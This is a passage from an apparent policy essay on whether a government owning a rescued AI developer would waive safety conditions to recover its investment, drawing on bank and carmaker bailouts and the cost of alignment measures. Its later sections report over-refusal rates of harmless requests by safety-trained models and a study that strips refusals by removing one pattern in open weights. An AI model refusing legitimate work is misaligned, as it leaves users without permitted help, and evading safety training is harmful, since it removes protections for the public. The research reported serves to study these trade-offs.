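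Directors also have legal duties. Elson and Goossen (2017), in *The Government's giant shadow in the boardroom*, warned that the government's representatives on a board face conflicting obligations. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock (2010) explained in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* that under the law of Delaware, where GM, Citigroup and AIG were all incorporated, directors must serve the company and all its shareholders, no matter who put them on the board. Directors who knowingly act against the company's interests can be personally liable. They might argue that pleasing a powerful government was good for the company, but Kahan and Rock found that the courts had not settled whether this defense would work.

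Directors who delayed a profitable model only to protect the public could therefore be taking a legal risk. The risk is smaller at OpenAI and Anthropic because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A release hold in the rescue contract would also make the risk much smaller, since directors who obeyed it would be protecting the company from a claim for breach. An active owner is in a stronger position when it also has a contract to enforce.

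### Who pays for a disaster?

A government might also be cautious out of self-interest, because it would pay for much of the damage if a model caused a catastrophe. Nader and Weissman made a similar argument about Citigroup's treatment of its customers. They saw "no taxpayer interest in generating profits by ripping off consumers", because the consumers were taxpayers too. Similarly, a government gains little from a higher share price if its citizens lose more in an attack on their hospitals and banks.

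The earlier model can include this. In that example, a government with 60% of the shares waived a hold that would have prevented $10 billion of expected harm, because its $4.8 billion share of the firm's loss raised the hold's total cost to $12.8 billion.

Now suppose that $250 billion of the catastrophe's $1 trillion cost would come out of the government's budget, for emergency work, repairs and compensation, and that another $100 billion would be the value of the company, which would become worthless. By cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the hold saves the budget an expected $2.5 billion, plus $0.6 billion on the government's shares. Officials who count budget losses twice now value the hold at $13.1 billion, so they keep it.

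Most of that change doesn't come from owning shares, since the government would pay the $250 billion anyway. Owning 60% of the firm adds $0.6 billion to the case for keeping the hold and $4.8 billion to the case for waiving it. The first figure is small because a shareholder can lose only the value of its shares, even if the firm causes ten times that much harm. A rescue can also protect the firm from claims by people it has injured. Nader and Weissman objected that GM's bankruptcy had extinguished the claims of people already hurt by defects in its cars, and that the new company accepted liability for future victims only under public pressure. An AI rescue on similar terms would give the owner even less reason to fear an accident.

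Ownership may matter more for political blame. If a private company causes a disaster, ministers can blame its managers. This is harder if the government owned most of the company and a minister signed the waiver that allowed the launch. Fear of blame could make an owner stricter than an ordinary regulator, especially if the danger is immediate and easy to trace to one model. But a government that follows the 2009 doctrine plans to sell soon, and its ministers may expect any disaster to happen under their successors.

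### What the courts can do

In a 2010 article, Kahan and Rock doubted that the law could do much to restrain a government that controls a company. They imagined the Treasury controlling both a carmaker and a finance company, and pressing the finance company to lend to the carmaker on unusually cheap terms. If a private investor did this, the finance company's other shareholders could sue in Delaware, where the courts would examine whether the price and the process were fair.

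The federal government, by contrast, has sovereign immunity, so people can sue it only in ways Congress has allowed, and only in federal court. Kahan and Rock examined the main options for suing and found each uncertain. They thought no rational lawyer would take such a case for a share of the winnings. A suit in Delaware to block the loan itself had better prospects, but they advised the state's courts to avoid a confrontation with the federal government.

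Much of the government's pressure on the firm would be informal and never come before a court. Kahan and Rock pointed out that friendly advice from a Treasury official at a cocktail party means something different to a chief executive when the government controls 30% to 80% of the company.

*When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* (Kahan and Rock, 2011) examines several arrangements meant to keep politics out: shares without votes, independent directors, trusts and separate management companies. Kahan and Rock wrote in a summary that none of these offered "robust protection" to the other shareholders. They concluded that the choice was between inventing something better and ending government control quickly.

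Kahan and Rock were worried about a government that sacrifices a company's profits for political goals. A government that waives a safety condition to raise the share price does the opposite, and the other shareholders gain from it. The courts would probably help even less than in their example, because the shareholders have no reason to sue, and the people whom the condition protects own no shares and did not sign the contract.

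### Separate agencies

The simplest way to separate the two decisions is to give them to different agencies. In *The Government Shareholder*, Templin proposed an independent authority to manage the government's investments, with "ethical walls" between it and the agencies that regulate the companies. S. Yash Kalash made a similar proposal for AI in Tech Policy Press. He would put the shares in a separate public fund, limit or suspend their voting rights, and leave safety rules to independent regulators and courts. Partial public ownership would not exempt the company from those rules.

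In a rescue, the Treasury would sign the contract that contains the safety conditions, so the contract or a law would have to give the safety agency the sole right to waive them. The fund could still ask for a waiver, but the officials deciding on it would not have to explain a loss on the shares.

Kahan and Rock's objection applies here too. If the same president appoints the heads of both bodies, a phone call to the safety agency can undo the separation without leaving a record. The Special Master's firmness on pay suggests that a separate office can resist the companies, but it does not show that one could resist a president who wanted to announce a profit.

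Templin also suggested a way to reduce the pressure. He would judge a financial investment by the wealth it creates, but a social investment by how far it achieves its social goal. If a government announced at the time of the rescue that it would judge the result partly by the firm's safety record, a minister who later sold at a loss could cite a good safety record as part of what the money achieved. Most of the experts whom the GAO consulted about the carmakers disliked this approach and wanted the Treasury to act as a commercial investor, but one thought the Treasury should count the jobs it saved as part of its return.

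### An independent trust

A trust takes control of the shares away from government officials. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York set one up for AIG, with three trustees who controlled 77.9% of the votes. None of them could work for the Treasury or the New York Fed, although they needed the New York Fed's approval and had to consult the Treasury. Brown and Clowers told Congress that a trust could reduce conflicts of interest and outside pressure, but would also largely remove the government's accountability for the investment.

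Some of that lost accountability could help protect safety conditions. A minister who cannot decide when to sell the shares will get less blame if the shares are sold at a loss, and so has less reason to grant a waiver that raises their price. But the taxpayer still receives the proceeds, and trustees can be instructed to seek a high price. Considine, Feldberg and Foshee (2009), the three AIG trustees, told Congress that they had to vote "with a view towards maximizing the value" of the stock. Trustees with that duty would probably ask for every waiver that helped the share price. A trust should therefore hold the shares but have no power over the safety conditions.

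A trust would not necessarily stop the government from influencing the firm, either. Davidoff found that officials still had real control over AIG behind the scenes. The company repeatedly replaced directors and top executives at the request of the Federal Reserve or the Treasury, and a senior Treasury official met regularly with its executives. His account supports Kahan and Rock's view that a trust is weak protection against informal influence.

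The Treasury did not put the shares it bought with TARP money into trusts, because it thought the 2008 rescue law prohibited this. *Treasury Inc* (Verret, 2010) examines a bill that would have moved those investments into trusts with independent trustees. A government that wanted a trust for an AI firm would do well to settle whether the law allows one before it needs it.

### A written test and public notice

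A rescue contract could also limit the reasons for a waiver. It might allow one only if the safety agency finds in writing that the condition no longer reduces the risk, or that a cheaper measure would reduce it just as much. It could forbid officials from considering the share price, the planned sale date or the firm's need for cash. A firm running out of money would then have to ask openly for more public funds instead of getting the same help through a waiver.

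Such a test would have more force in a law than in a contract that both parties can amend. A law might also make court challenges easier. Kahan and Rock noted that the government could defend its conduct in the 2008 rescues by arguing that Congress had left the decision to the agency's discretion. That argument is weaker if the law lists the permitted reasons. If somebody outside the government also had the right to sue, a court could block an improper waiver. But it would struggle to overrule an agency that wanted a higher share price and wrote that the risk had fallen, because the evidence about a new model is often ambiguous.

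Public notice would rely on politics instead. The government would publish each waiver several weeks before it took effect, with the reasons, the size of its stake and any plan to sell. Kahan and Rock argued that owning shares makes it politically easier for a government to interfere because the interference is harder to see. Publishing waivers would make it politically harder, but might also lead the government to ignore a breach rather than sign a waiver.

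The notice rule should therefore cover breaches as well. An AI firm could publish a compliance certificate every three months, like those under TARP, and list any breach in it. The contract could require the government to respond within 30 days. For the most dangerous models, contracts should require the agency's signed approval before launch, rather than allow launch unless the agency objects, so that a model isn't released just because the agency did nothing.

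### Shares that a firm has to earn

The Chrysler rescue included a reward for meeting a public goal. The Italian carmaker Fiat started with 20% of the restructured company, while the US Treasury had 9.85%, Canada had 2.5% and a trust for workers' health care held the rest. Brown and Clowers reported that the shareholders had agreed to increase Fiat's stake if Chrysler met certain targets. For example, Fiat would receive another 5% if Chrysler built a car in the United States that could travel 40 miles on a gallon of fuel.

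This gives the government a financial reason not to be lenient, because Fiat's extra shares reduce the other owners' portions. If they all gave up shares in proportion, the Treasury's stake would fall from 9.85% to about 9.2%, so a Treasury that cared only about its money would want proof that the car achieved 40 miles per gallon. Canada and the workers' trust would have the same reason to object if American officials quietly relaxed the target. This arrangement addresses Kahan and Rock's criticism better than a trust does, because it gives other parties with contractual rights a financial reason to resist a favor.

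An AI rescue could let the private owners earn shares back from the government when a model passes an outside review, or after each year without a serious breach. Unless the contract also had a penalty for breaches, the reward would have to be worth more than the owners lose by complying. Suppose the firm is worth $40 billion and private investors own 40% of it. A safety hold that costs the firm $8 billion costs them $3.2 billion, while an extra 5% of the shares is worth only $2 billion, so they would be better off breaking the hold and giving up the reward.

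Fuel economy is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. An agreed test can establish whether a car reaches 40 miles per gallon, and the result will be the same next year. A model can pass a review and turn out to be dangerous later, when users find new ways to use it. The contract could delay the shares for a few years and cancel them if serious problems appear, but the government would then have to stay involved longer than the 2009 doctrine intended.

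## The case for putting recovery first, or for no government stake

Separate agencies, trusts and written tests would make it harder for a government to relax its safety conditions to get its money back. But officials who have run rescues sometimes argue that relaxing a condition is the right decision. Other critics think the government should never own the firm.

### Recovery first

A rescue is supposed to make a firm viable, meaning able to pay its bills without more public money. A condition that prevents this defeats the purpose. If the firm fails, taxpayers lose what they put in, employees lose their jobs, and customers may move to a foreign competitor that has made no promises about safety. On this view, a government that waives the condition is protecting the public's investment.

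Treasury officials made this argument about executive pay. Patricia Geoghegan, who succeeded Kenneth Feinberg as Special Master, said in a Treasury statement that each decision had to balance limiting pay against "keeping the companies competitive so they can repay taxpayers". SIGTARP, the watchdog for the rescue fund, found that Feinberg could not effectively restrain pay at seven rescued companies because his most important goal was to get them to repay. Feinberg told the auditors that Treasury officials had pressed him to let the companies pay enough to stay competitive.

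In the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Response to SIGTARP Draft Audit Report* (2013), officials insisted that the pay office had limited excessive pay and met its legal duties. That same year, the Treasury approved cash salaries above its own $500,000 guideline for 16 of 47 top employees at GM and its former finance arm, Ally, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auditor Blasts Executive Pay at Bailed-out GM, Ally*. Officials gave repayment as a reason for loosening the pay limits, so the limits are weaker evidence than they first appear that a government owner will hold firm. SIGTARP (2014) complained that the Treasury had still not developed robust criteria for its decisions. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because releasing a model without its safety review might endanger bystanders, which overpaying an executive does not.

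Governments have also eased safety rules to help carmakers recover. In 1980, months after Congress authorized up to $1.5 billion in loan guarantees for Chrysler, President Jimmy Carter promised to change planned regulations in ways that would add about $500 million to American carmakers' cash flow. The Time article *Carter's Auto Rescue Sortie* reported that the government would drop some emissions standards and loosen limits on factory workers' exposure to toxic materials.

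President Reagan went further in April 1981, after the auto industry lost $4.3 billion in a year. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1981), he blamed "strangling regulations" for some of the layoffs and promised to help carmakers compete at home and abroad. His task force wanted to review a requirement for air bags or other automatic restraints and to drop crash standards for bumpers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US seeks letup to aid Detroit*. The administration estimated its proposals would save consumers more than $8 billion over five years.

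The government had a repayment interest in Chrysler because it had guaranteed the company's loans and held warrants on its shares. But it also relaxed the rules for GM and Ford, in which it had no stake. Concern about jobs and Japanese imports was apparently enough reason to do so. The regulator scrapped the restraint requirement later in 1981, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the regulator had not given an adequate reason.

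In AI, the feared competitor is usually China. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) quotes the technology journalist Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that if winning the race with China is existential, bailouts "seem like the natural endpoint". A government that rescued a developer to win that race would struggle to explain holding back the firm's best model for six months.

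Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) warned that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others. The warning was about job losses, and the proposed answer was to apply the same rules to every firm. A law could likewise impose a release hold on all developers. The rescued firm would then lose fewer customers to domestic rivals, though it could still lose some to foreign ones.

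### When a waiver would be justified

The recovery-first argument justifies waiving a safety condition only if there is evidence that complying would make the firm fail, not just earn less. An independent auditor should check the cash forecasts, because a firm that wants a waiver has an incentive to understate them.

The government would also need to know that the safety condition is a major cause of the firm's trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979* lists managerial errors, foreign competition, regulation and an energy shortage as possible reasons why Chrysler's share of the US market fell from 16% in 1967 to 8.6% in 1980. Waiving safety rules would not have corrected the managerial errors, and even Lee Iacocca, Chrysler's chairman, told Congress that "half of all Chrysler's problems were tough management mistakes", according to the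 Heritage Foundation's *The Chrysler Bail-Out Bust*.

If the firm's problem is a temporary shortage of cash, the government could lend it more. In the first example, a $6 billion loan would replace all the income the firm expected to lose during the six-month hold. If the government borrowed the money at 5%, it would pay about $150 million in interest over those six months and risk losing the $6 billion. A waiver makes more sense if the legislature refuses to lend, or if most customers would have signed long contracts elsewhere by the time the review ended.

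The earlier model can include the risk of collapse. In its main example, the hold prevented $10 billion of expected harm and cost society $8 billion. Suppose the hold also makes the firm 10 percentage points more likely to collapse, and a collapse would cost society another $30 billion. This adds $3 billion to the hold's expected cost, bringing it to $11 billion, which is more than the harm it prevents. Unless the firm can get cash elsewhere, even a government that owned no shares should grant the waiver.

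The conclusion then depends on whether $30 billion is a fair estimate. It should include the damage to lenders, suppliers and customers who cannot easily switch, but not sales that simply move to another American developer. If the firm's collapse would do enough damage to justify a rescue, that damage is also a reason to waive any safety condition that threatens to cause a collapse, which is awkward for anyone who wants both a rescue and strict conditions.

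### Owners that interfere too much

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that government owners interfere too much in business decisions, citing three European companies.

Germany kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after privatizing it in 1996. R Street says the company used its political backing to resist competition and lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network, which left Germany behind other European countries in broadband. Slow internet is inefficient but doesn't endanger the public. The case is also an odd example of government interference, because the company was trying to influence the government. If anything, it supports the opposite worry, that a firm with a government owner will seek gentler regulation.

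A production crisis at Airbus in 2006 put the A380, its largest airliner, more than two years behind schedule and cost the parent company an initial $7 billion. R Street blames the political structure the government owners had imposed. The French president and the German chancellor then negotiated over which country's factories would lose jobs, and Airbus's chief executive called political interference "a poison". The dispute was about money and jobs, and R Street does not suggest it made the aircraft less safe.

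In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault temporarily from 15% to almost 20%. It used the extra votes to block a resolution, backed by Renault's board, that would have kept one vote for each share. The government wanted the double votes that a French law gave to long-term shareholders. The dispute was about control, not safety, but it shows that a government with a minority stake can win a vote it cares about. A government shareholder could use its votes in the same way to defend a safety condition.

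R Street says these cases reduced economic efficiency, lost shareholders money and limited managers' independence. Its main concern about AI is that officials would use a stake to influence what models tell people. Its senior fellow Adam Thierer objected that the proposed OpenAI stake would give the government more control over a leading technology industry (R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*).

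A government that interferes as an owner could still be lenient about safety. It might make an AI developer keep an unprofitable office open to please local voters, as the Trump administration did with a U.S. Steel plant in Illinois, and then let the developer launch a risky model early to pay for the office.

In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) share Nat Purser's worry about weak enforcement. But they write for the libertarian Cato Institute and oppose heavy regulation of AI in general, so their version of keeping the government out of the company would not lead to strict release holds.

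The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 1971 warning from the economist Alfred Kahn. Kahn wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance is always under some pressure to protect the companies it regulates, because it relies on them to provide the service. The regulators he described owned no shares in those companies, so the pressure does not depend on ownership. A government that rescued an AI developer with a loan would take on a similar responsibility for the firm's survival and could face the same pressure.

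### Letting the firm fail

A government that refuses to rescue the firm has no investment to protect. Albergotti thinks no technology company is too big to fail. He describes such companies as groups of talented people and thinks it is useful when a failure scatters them. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, almost every employee threatened to leave for Microsoft. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, ruled out a bailout in November 2025 on similar grounds, writing that the United States had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. He has since called Senator Sanders's proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

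Mallaby also thought that OpenAI's disappearance would probably not matter. His podcast guest Jonathan Hillman, who tracks government stakes for the Council on Foreign Relations, saw two main criteria behind most recent stakes: the industry is strategically important, and private investors are not putting in enough money. A failing AI developer could seem to meet both even if investors abandoned it because it is badly run and still finance its competitors. In that case the industry has no shortage of capital, and the argument for a rescue is weak.

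If Sacks and Mallaby are right, the example's $30 billion estimate for the cost of collapse is far too high, and the case for a waiver based on it is weaker. But the technology would survive the firm's failure. A bankruptcy court could sell the firm's models and computers to a buyer that has accepted no safety conditions, and the firm's researchers could take their knowledge to a less careful competitor. A government that lets an AI firm fail would therefore need general safety laws, or a say in who may buy the models.

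Some people accept government ownership in a rescue but not otherwise. Steven Rattner, who ran the Obama administration's takeover of GM, said that President Trump's recent dealings with companies could reasonably be called "extortion" (Avi-Yonah, 2026, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*).

### Taxing the industry instead of owning it

Thierer prefers "broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations" to government ownership. Anthropic's position is less clear. A source told Reuters in July 2026 that the company had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic's June framework lists levies on AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), as a possible response to very high unemployment. But the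 same list includes public wealth funds with stakes in AI, and Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that scenario. It already proposes, however, that AI company shares could help fund investment accounts for ordinary Americans.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax to pay for long-term income support. He separately wants the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. Under these two policies, the government would hold no shares in the developer of a model it blocked.

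In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that it wholly owns. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) reported that the pledge came as public reactions to AI were growing more negative. Since the company would keep the shares, the pledge gives the government no stake to protect.

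A tax does not entirely remove the conflict, as the existing 21% corporate tax shows. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker, who compares that tax to a partnership in which the government shares losses as well as profits, because companies can deduct past losses from later profits. How much the conflict shrinks depends on who gains from a safety rule. The table uses the earlier figure of $8 billion for one firm's lost profit and assumes that every firm pays the full 21% on its profits.

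| What the safety rule does | Loss on a 60% stake in one firm | Loss from a 21% tax on all US AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Delays one firm, and US rivals gain $6bn | $4.8bn | $0.4bn |
| Delays one firm, and no US rival gains | $4.8bn | $1.7bn |
| Costs five firms $8bn each, and no US rival gains | $4.8bn | $8.4bn |

In the first row, the government recovers most of the lost tax from the firm's rivals. In the earlier example with these figures, a government with a 60% stake waived a hold that would have prevented $5 billion of harm. A government with no stake would have only the lost tax to consider. Even if its officials counted each lost budget dollar twice, the hold's cost to society would rise from $2 billion to only about $2.4 billion, so they would keep the hold.

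But in the last row, the government has more to lose under the tax than under the stake. Taxing the industry therefore protects a condition on one rescued firm much better than it protects a rule that slows every developer.

Tax officials have no break-even price to reach and no sale to time. Tax receipts from AI are mixed with those from other industries, so a minister is unlikely to face a headline about the revenue lost by delaying one release. A levy on tokens or revenue would tie the government's income more closely to sales than a profit tax does, and would raise money even from firms that make no profit.

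A tax paid in shares loses most of these advantages. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose work inspired Senator Sanders's bill, say it would align the Treasury with investors who want to preserve the value of their shares. They consider this a benefit, because a company could no longer report large profits to shareholders and none to the tax authorities. But the alignment would give officials a reason to dislike a release hold. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* suggests that a public trust with a large enough stake could sell shares regularly. The trust would then want a good price at every sale.

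An ordinary tax could change who repays a rescue, though it cannot save a firm that runs out of cash next week. The 2008 law that created TARP required the president to propose a way to recover any shortfall from the financial industry. A government could lend to a failing AI developer on similar terms and cover any loss with a levy on all large developers. Officials could then recover the public's money without waiving the rescued firm's safety conditions, although rivals would object to paying for a competitor's mistakes.

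## The alignment-tax argument and what safety measures cost

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make an AI system safe. Its size matters whether a government owns AI companies or only taxes them. A government that owns a firm and wants its money back gains nothing by waiving a safety condition that costs the firm nothing, and very little by waiving one that adds 1% to the firm's computing bill.

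### Paying the tax or reducing it

According to Wiktionary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used the phrase "alignment tax" in an August 2019 talk and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano was describing a possible tension between an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" and one that is as competent as possible. Yudkowsky had argued in a 2017 essay, listed in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, that aligning a very capable AI would add significantly to its development time.

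According to the EA Forum entry, Paul Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. One is to find ways to pay it, by persuading individual developers to accept the cost or helping a group of them accept it together. The other is to reduce it, by favoring kinds of AI that are easier to align or making existing kinds easier to align. Commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah counted part of AI policy work as improving the ability to pay the tax.

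A safety condition in a rescue is a way of paying the alignment tax. The firm accepts the cost because it needs the money, and the government bears part of it through its stake. But a government that wants to be repaid should much prefer to reduce the tax, because a cheaper safeguard raises the value of its shares without reducing anyone's protection. Required safety spending is therefore more attractive to an owner than it first looks, provided the money goes to research on cheaper methods. But that research may take years, and a newly rescued firm needs revenue now.

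Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax means that the safer model does some task worse. Leike suggested measuring this by how much extra computing the safer model needs to match the other model's performance. If it must answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the three extra attempts add 30% (Leike counted all four and wrote 40%).

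A development tax is the cost of researchers, computing and human raters. Leike guessed that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5% to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of this cost doesn't grow with the size of the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a working model and having one safe enough to release. For GPT-3 it was about nine months, and OpenAI later cut it to about three by reusing its tools. Leike warned that more capable models would eventually need new methods, so the delay could grow again.

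Some of these costs give an owner more reason to waive a safety condition than others. Waiving a requirement to fund safety research doesn't recover money the firm has already spent. A filter that checks every conversation costs money every day, so switching it off raises profits from then on. A performance loss also continues for as long as the firm sells the model. A government hoping to sell its shares soon therefore has the most reason to waive conditions that have running costs or delay the next release.

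### From a cost to a dropped safeguard

Suppose several companies have equally capable models, and one adds a safeguard that makes its model slower, more expensive or worse at some task. Customers who care about that task but not about the safeguard can switch to a competitor. Leike noted that switching is especially easy for businesses that use a model through an API, and he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. The company then has to drop the safeguard or lose customers. If it keeps the safeguard, many people end up using models without it anyway.

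Leike's example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. He cautioned that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

His argument holds only if there is no standard that every company must meet. But he also thought a firm without competitors would dislike the tax, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and every day of delay loses sales. A government that rescued the only company in its market would still get requests for waivers.

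When a firm asks to drop a safeguard, a government that expects repayment through its shares gains along with the firm if it agrees, unlike a regulator with no shares. If the government owns 60% of the firm, each dollar the firm saves is worth 60 cents to it. Customers may also get a faster or cheaper product. The people the safeguard protected lose, and they are usually not present when the request is discussed.

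*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and does little damage to the model's general ability. The paper's own technique, which adds made-up texts about AI behavior to the training data, had only a marginal effect on ability.

### What safety training does to reasoning

Researchers have measured the performance tax since at least 2021, when Amanda Askell and colleagues studied it in language models that are now far out of date, as *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts. The usual measure, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses, is the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterward.

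*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest losses in capability on record. The researchers took a 32-billion-parameter model that others had trained to reason step by step, and gave it five rounds of safety training on 1,000 examples. In one version, DirectRefusal, the examples paired each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, they contained long reasoning. The researchers then tested the model on mathematics and advanced science, and counted how many of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

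| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. A company would struggle to sell a model with that trade-off. The safety training took only about ten minutes on eight chips, so almost all of the alignment tax was lost performance rather than development expense. The model's owner would probably have lost less overall by spending more on safety.

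A model can also lose capability without becoming safer. When Huang and colleagues applied SafeChain to another model, LIMO32B, its science score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this sequence of training. Later work suggests that much of it came from the training method. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning together. Each training step adjusts the model slightly, and the adjustment that improves safety sometimes conflicts with the one that improves reasoning. Their method calculates both and removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. It also rewards the model separately for recognizing dangerous requests, avoiding harmful content, acting consistently with its own reasoning and offering useful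 advice.

The average score of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding and general knowledge went from 73.35 to 73.84, while its average safety score rose from 65.80 to 94.28. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same capability average fell slightly, from 65.50 to 64.82. The step that protects reasoning improved that model's score on one mathematics test, which was 93.06 with the step and 90.6 without it. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a knowledge test.

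The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviewed several kinds of evidence on the alignment tax and concluded that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that usefulness must fall. This matters for waivers because a firm seeking one can truthfully report that safety training halved its model's reasoning score, if it used a crude method. Officials hoping for a higher share price may not ask whether it tried a better one. A rescue contract could require the firm to show that it tested the known method that reduces performance least before asking for a waiver.

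### The customers a safe model turns away

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuses some harmless ones, and the customers who made those requests may leave. Reasoning scores don't measure this additional cost.

Sun and colleagues measured how often a model refused harmless prompts, many of which looked dangerous. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of them before safety training and 47.67% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the rate to 22.33% but made the model slightly less safe. Ordinary customers rarely write such prompts, so the share of real business at risk is much smaller. But that business is concentrated in a few fields, such as medicine, security and biology, where customers may also be willing to pay a lot.

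*BioFirewall* (2026) tested Anthropic's models on a task of this kind, screening biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins (76.4%) but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind. A laboratory that needed this screening would have good reason to stop using Sonnet, but it could switch to Opus and stay with Anthropic.

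Wrongful refusals can even hinder safety work such as content moderation, which requires reading offensive posts to remove them. *GMP* (2026), a test of how well models apply rules about harmful online content, found that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B failed to respond to more than 90% of the cases. *GMP* therefore excluded the model from its main comparison, and a company choosing a moderation tool would also rule it out.

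### The computing bill for filters

Developers also run separate programs that read conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic calls its programs constitutional classifiers because it trains them from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calculated the cost of running the first version from the average amount of text each classifier would have to read and write across 1,000 exchanges from real traffic.

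According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, that version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A later version takes about 1% of computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) attributes the saving to checking in two stages. The first check needs very little computing and screens everything by reading signals inside the model as it runs. A set of filters that needs more computing then examines only what the first check flags. The new system was also the hardest to break of the four that Anthropic compared, so the saving didn't come from weaker protection.

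OpenAI has sometimes spent more, and said in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. If the other 84% served customers, safety added about 19% to the computing bill. The company often starts a launch with strict rules and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, so 16% is closer to a peak than to a permanent level. For its later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, and described the computing cost as significant.

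The difference between 1% and 23.7% is large enough to change an owner's decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rescued developer spends $6 billion a year on computing for customers, and that a filter prevents $2 billion of expected harm a year. At 23.7%, the filter costs about $1.4 billion. If officials count each lost budget dollar twice, as in the earlier model, a government with more than about 41% of the shares would rather waive it. At 1%, the filter costs $60 million, and even a sole owner would keep it. By reducing the filter's computing costs, engineers at the rescued firm could therefore remove this conflict more completely than a trust or an independent fund would.

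Costs may fall further. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) describe a chip for small models, including filters. They expect a filter running on it to return a result in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than on Nvidia's B300. They have not yet manufactured the chip, and they work for the company that wants to sell it.

### Moonshot removes its hacking data

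Filters work only while the developer runs the model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes its Kimi models' weights, the files that let anyone run and modify them, so users can leave out the filters. Refusal training isn't much harder to remove. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of how the alignment tax varies between languages, created versions of four well-known models for comparison by removing a single pattern in the weights that produces refusals. The models kept most of their abilities.

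In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, which test AI for the British and American governments, jointly evaluated the hacking abilities of Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3. They wrote *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) less than two weeks after the model came out, while its weights were still due for release. A preliminary outside test can therefore be quick, and in this case public bodies supplied the testers.

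Moonshot wanted a more permanent way to limit hacking ability in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, than filters or refusal training. It had noticed that the model got better at hacking with more training, even though nobody had tried to teach it to hack. Before the release in October 2026, the company removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want a model that anyone can download to be better at hacking than every existing model.

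Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. Each model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The version trained on the full data succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version in 81.0%.

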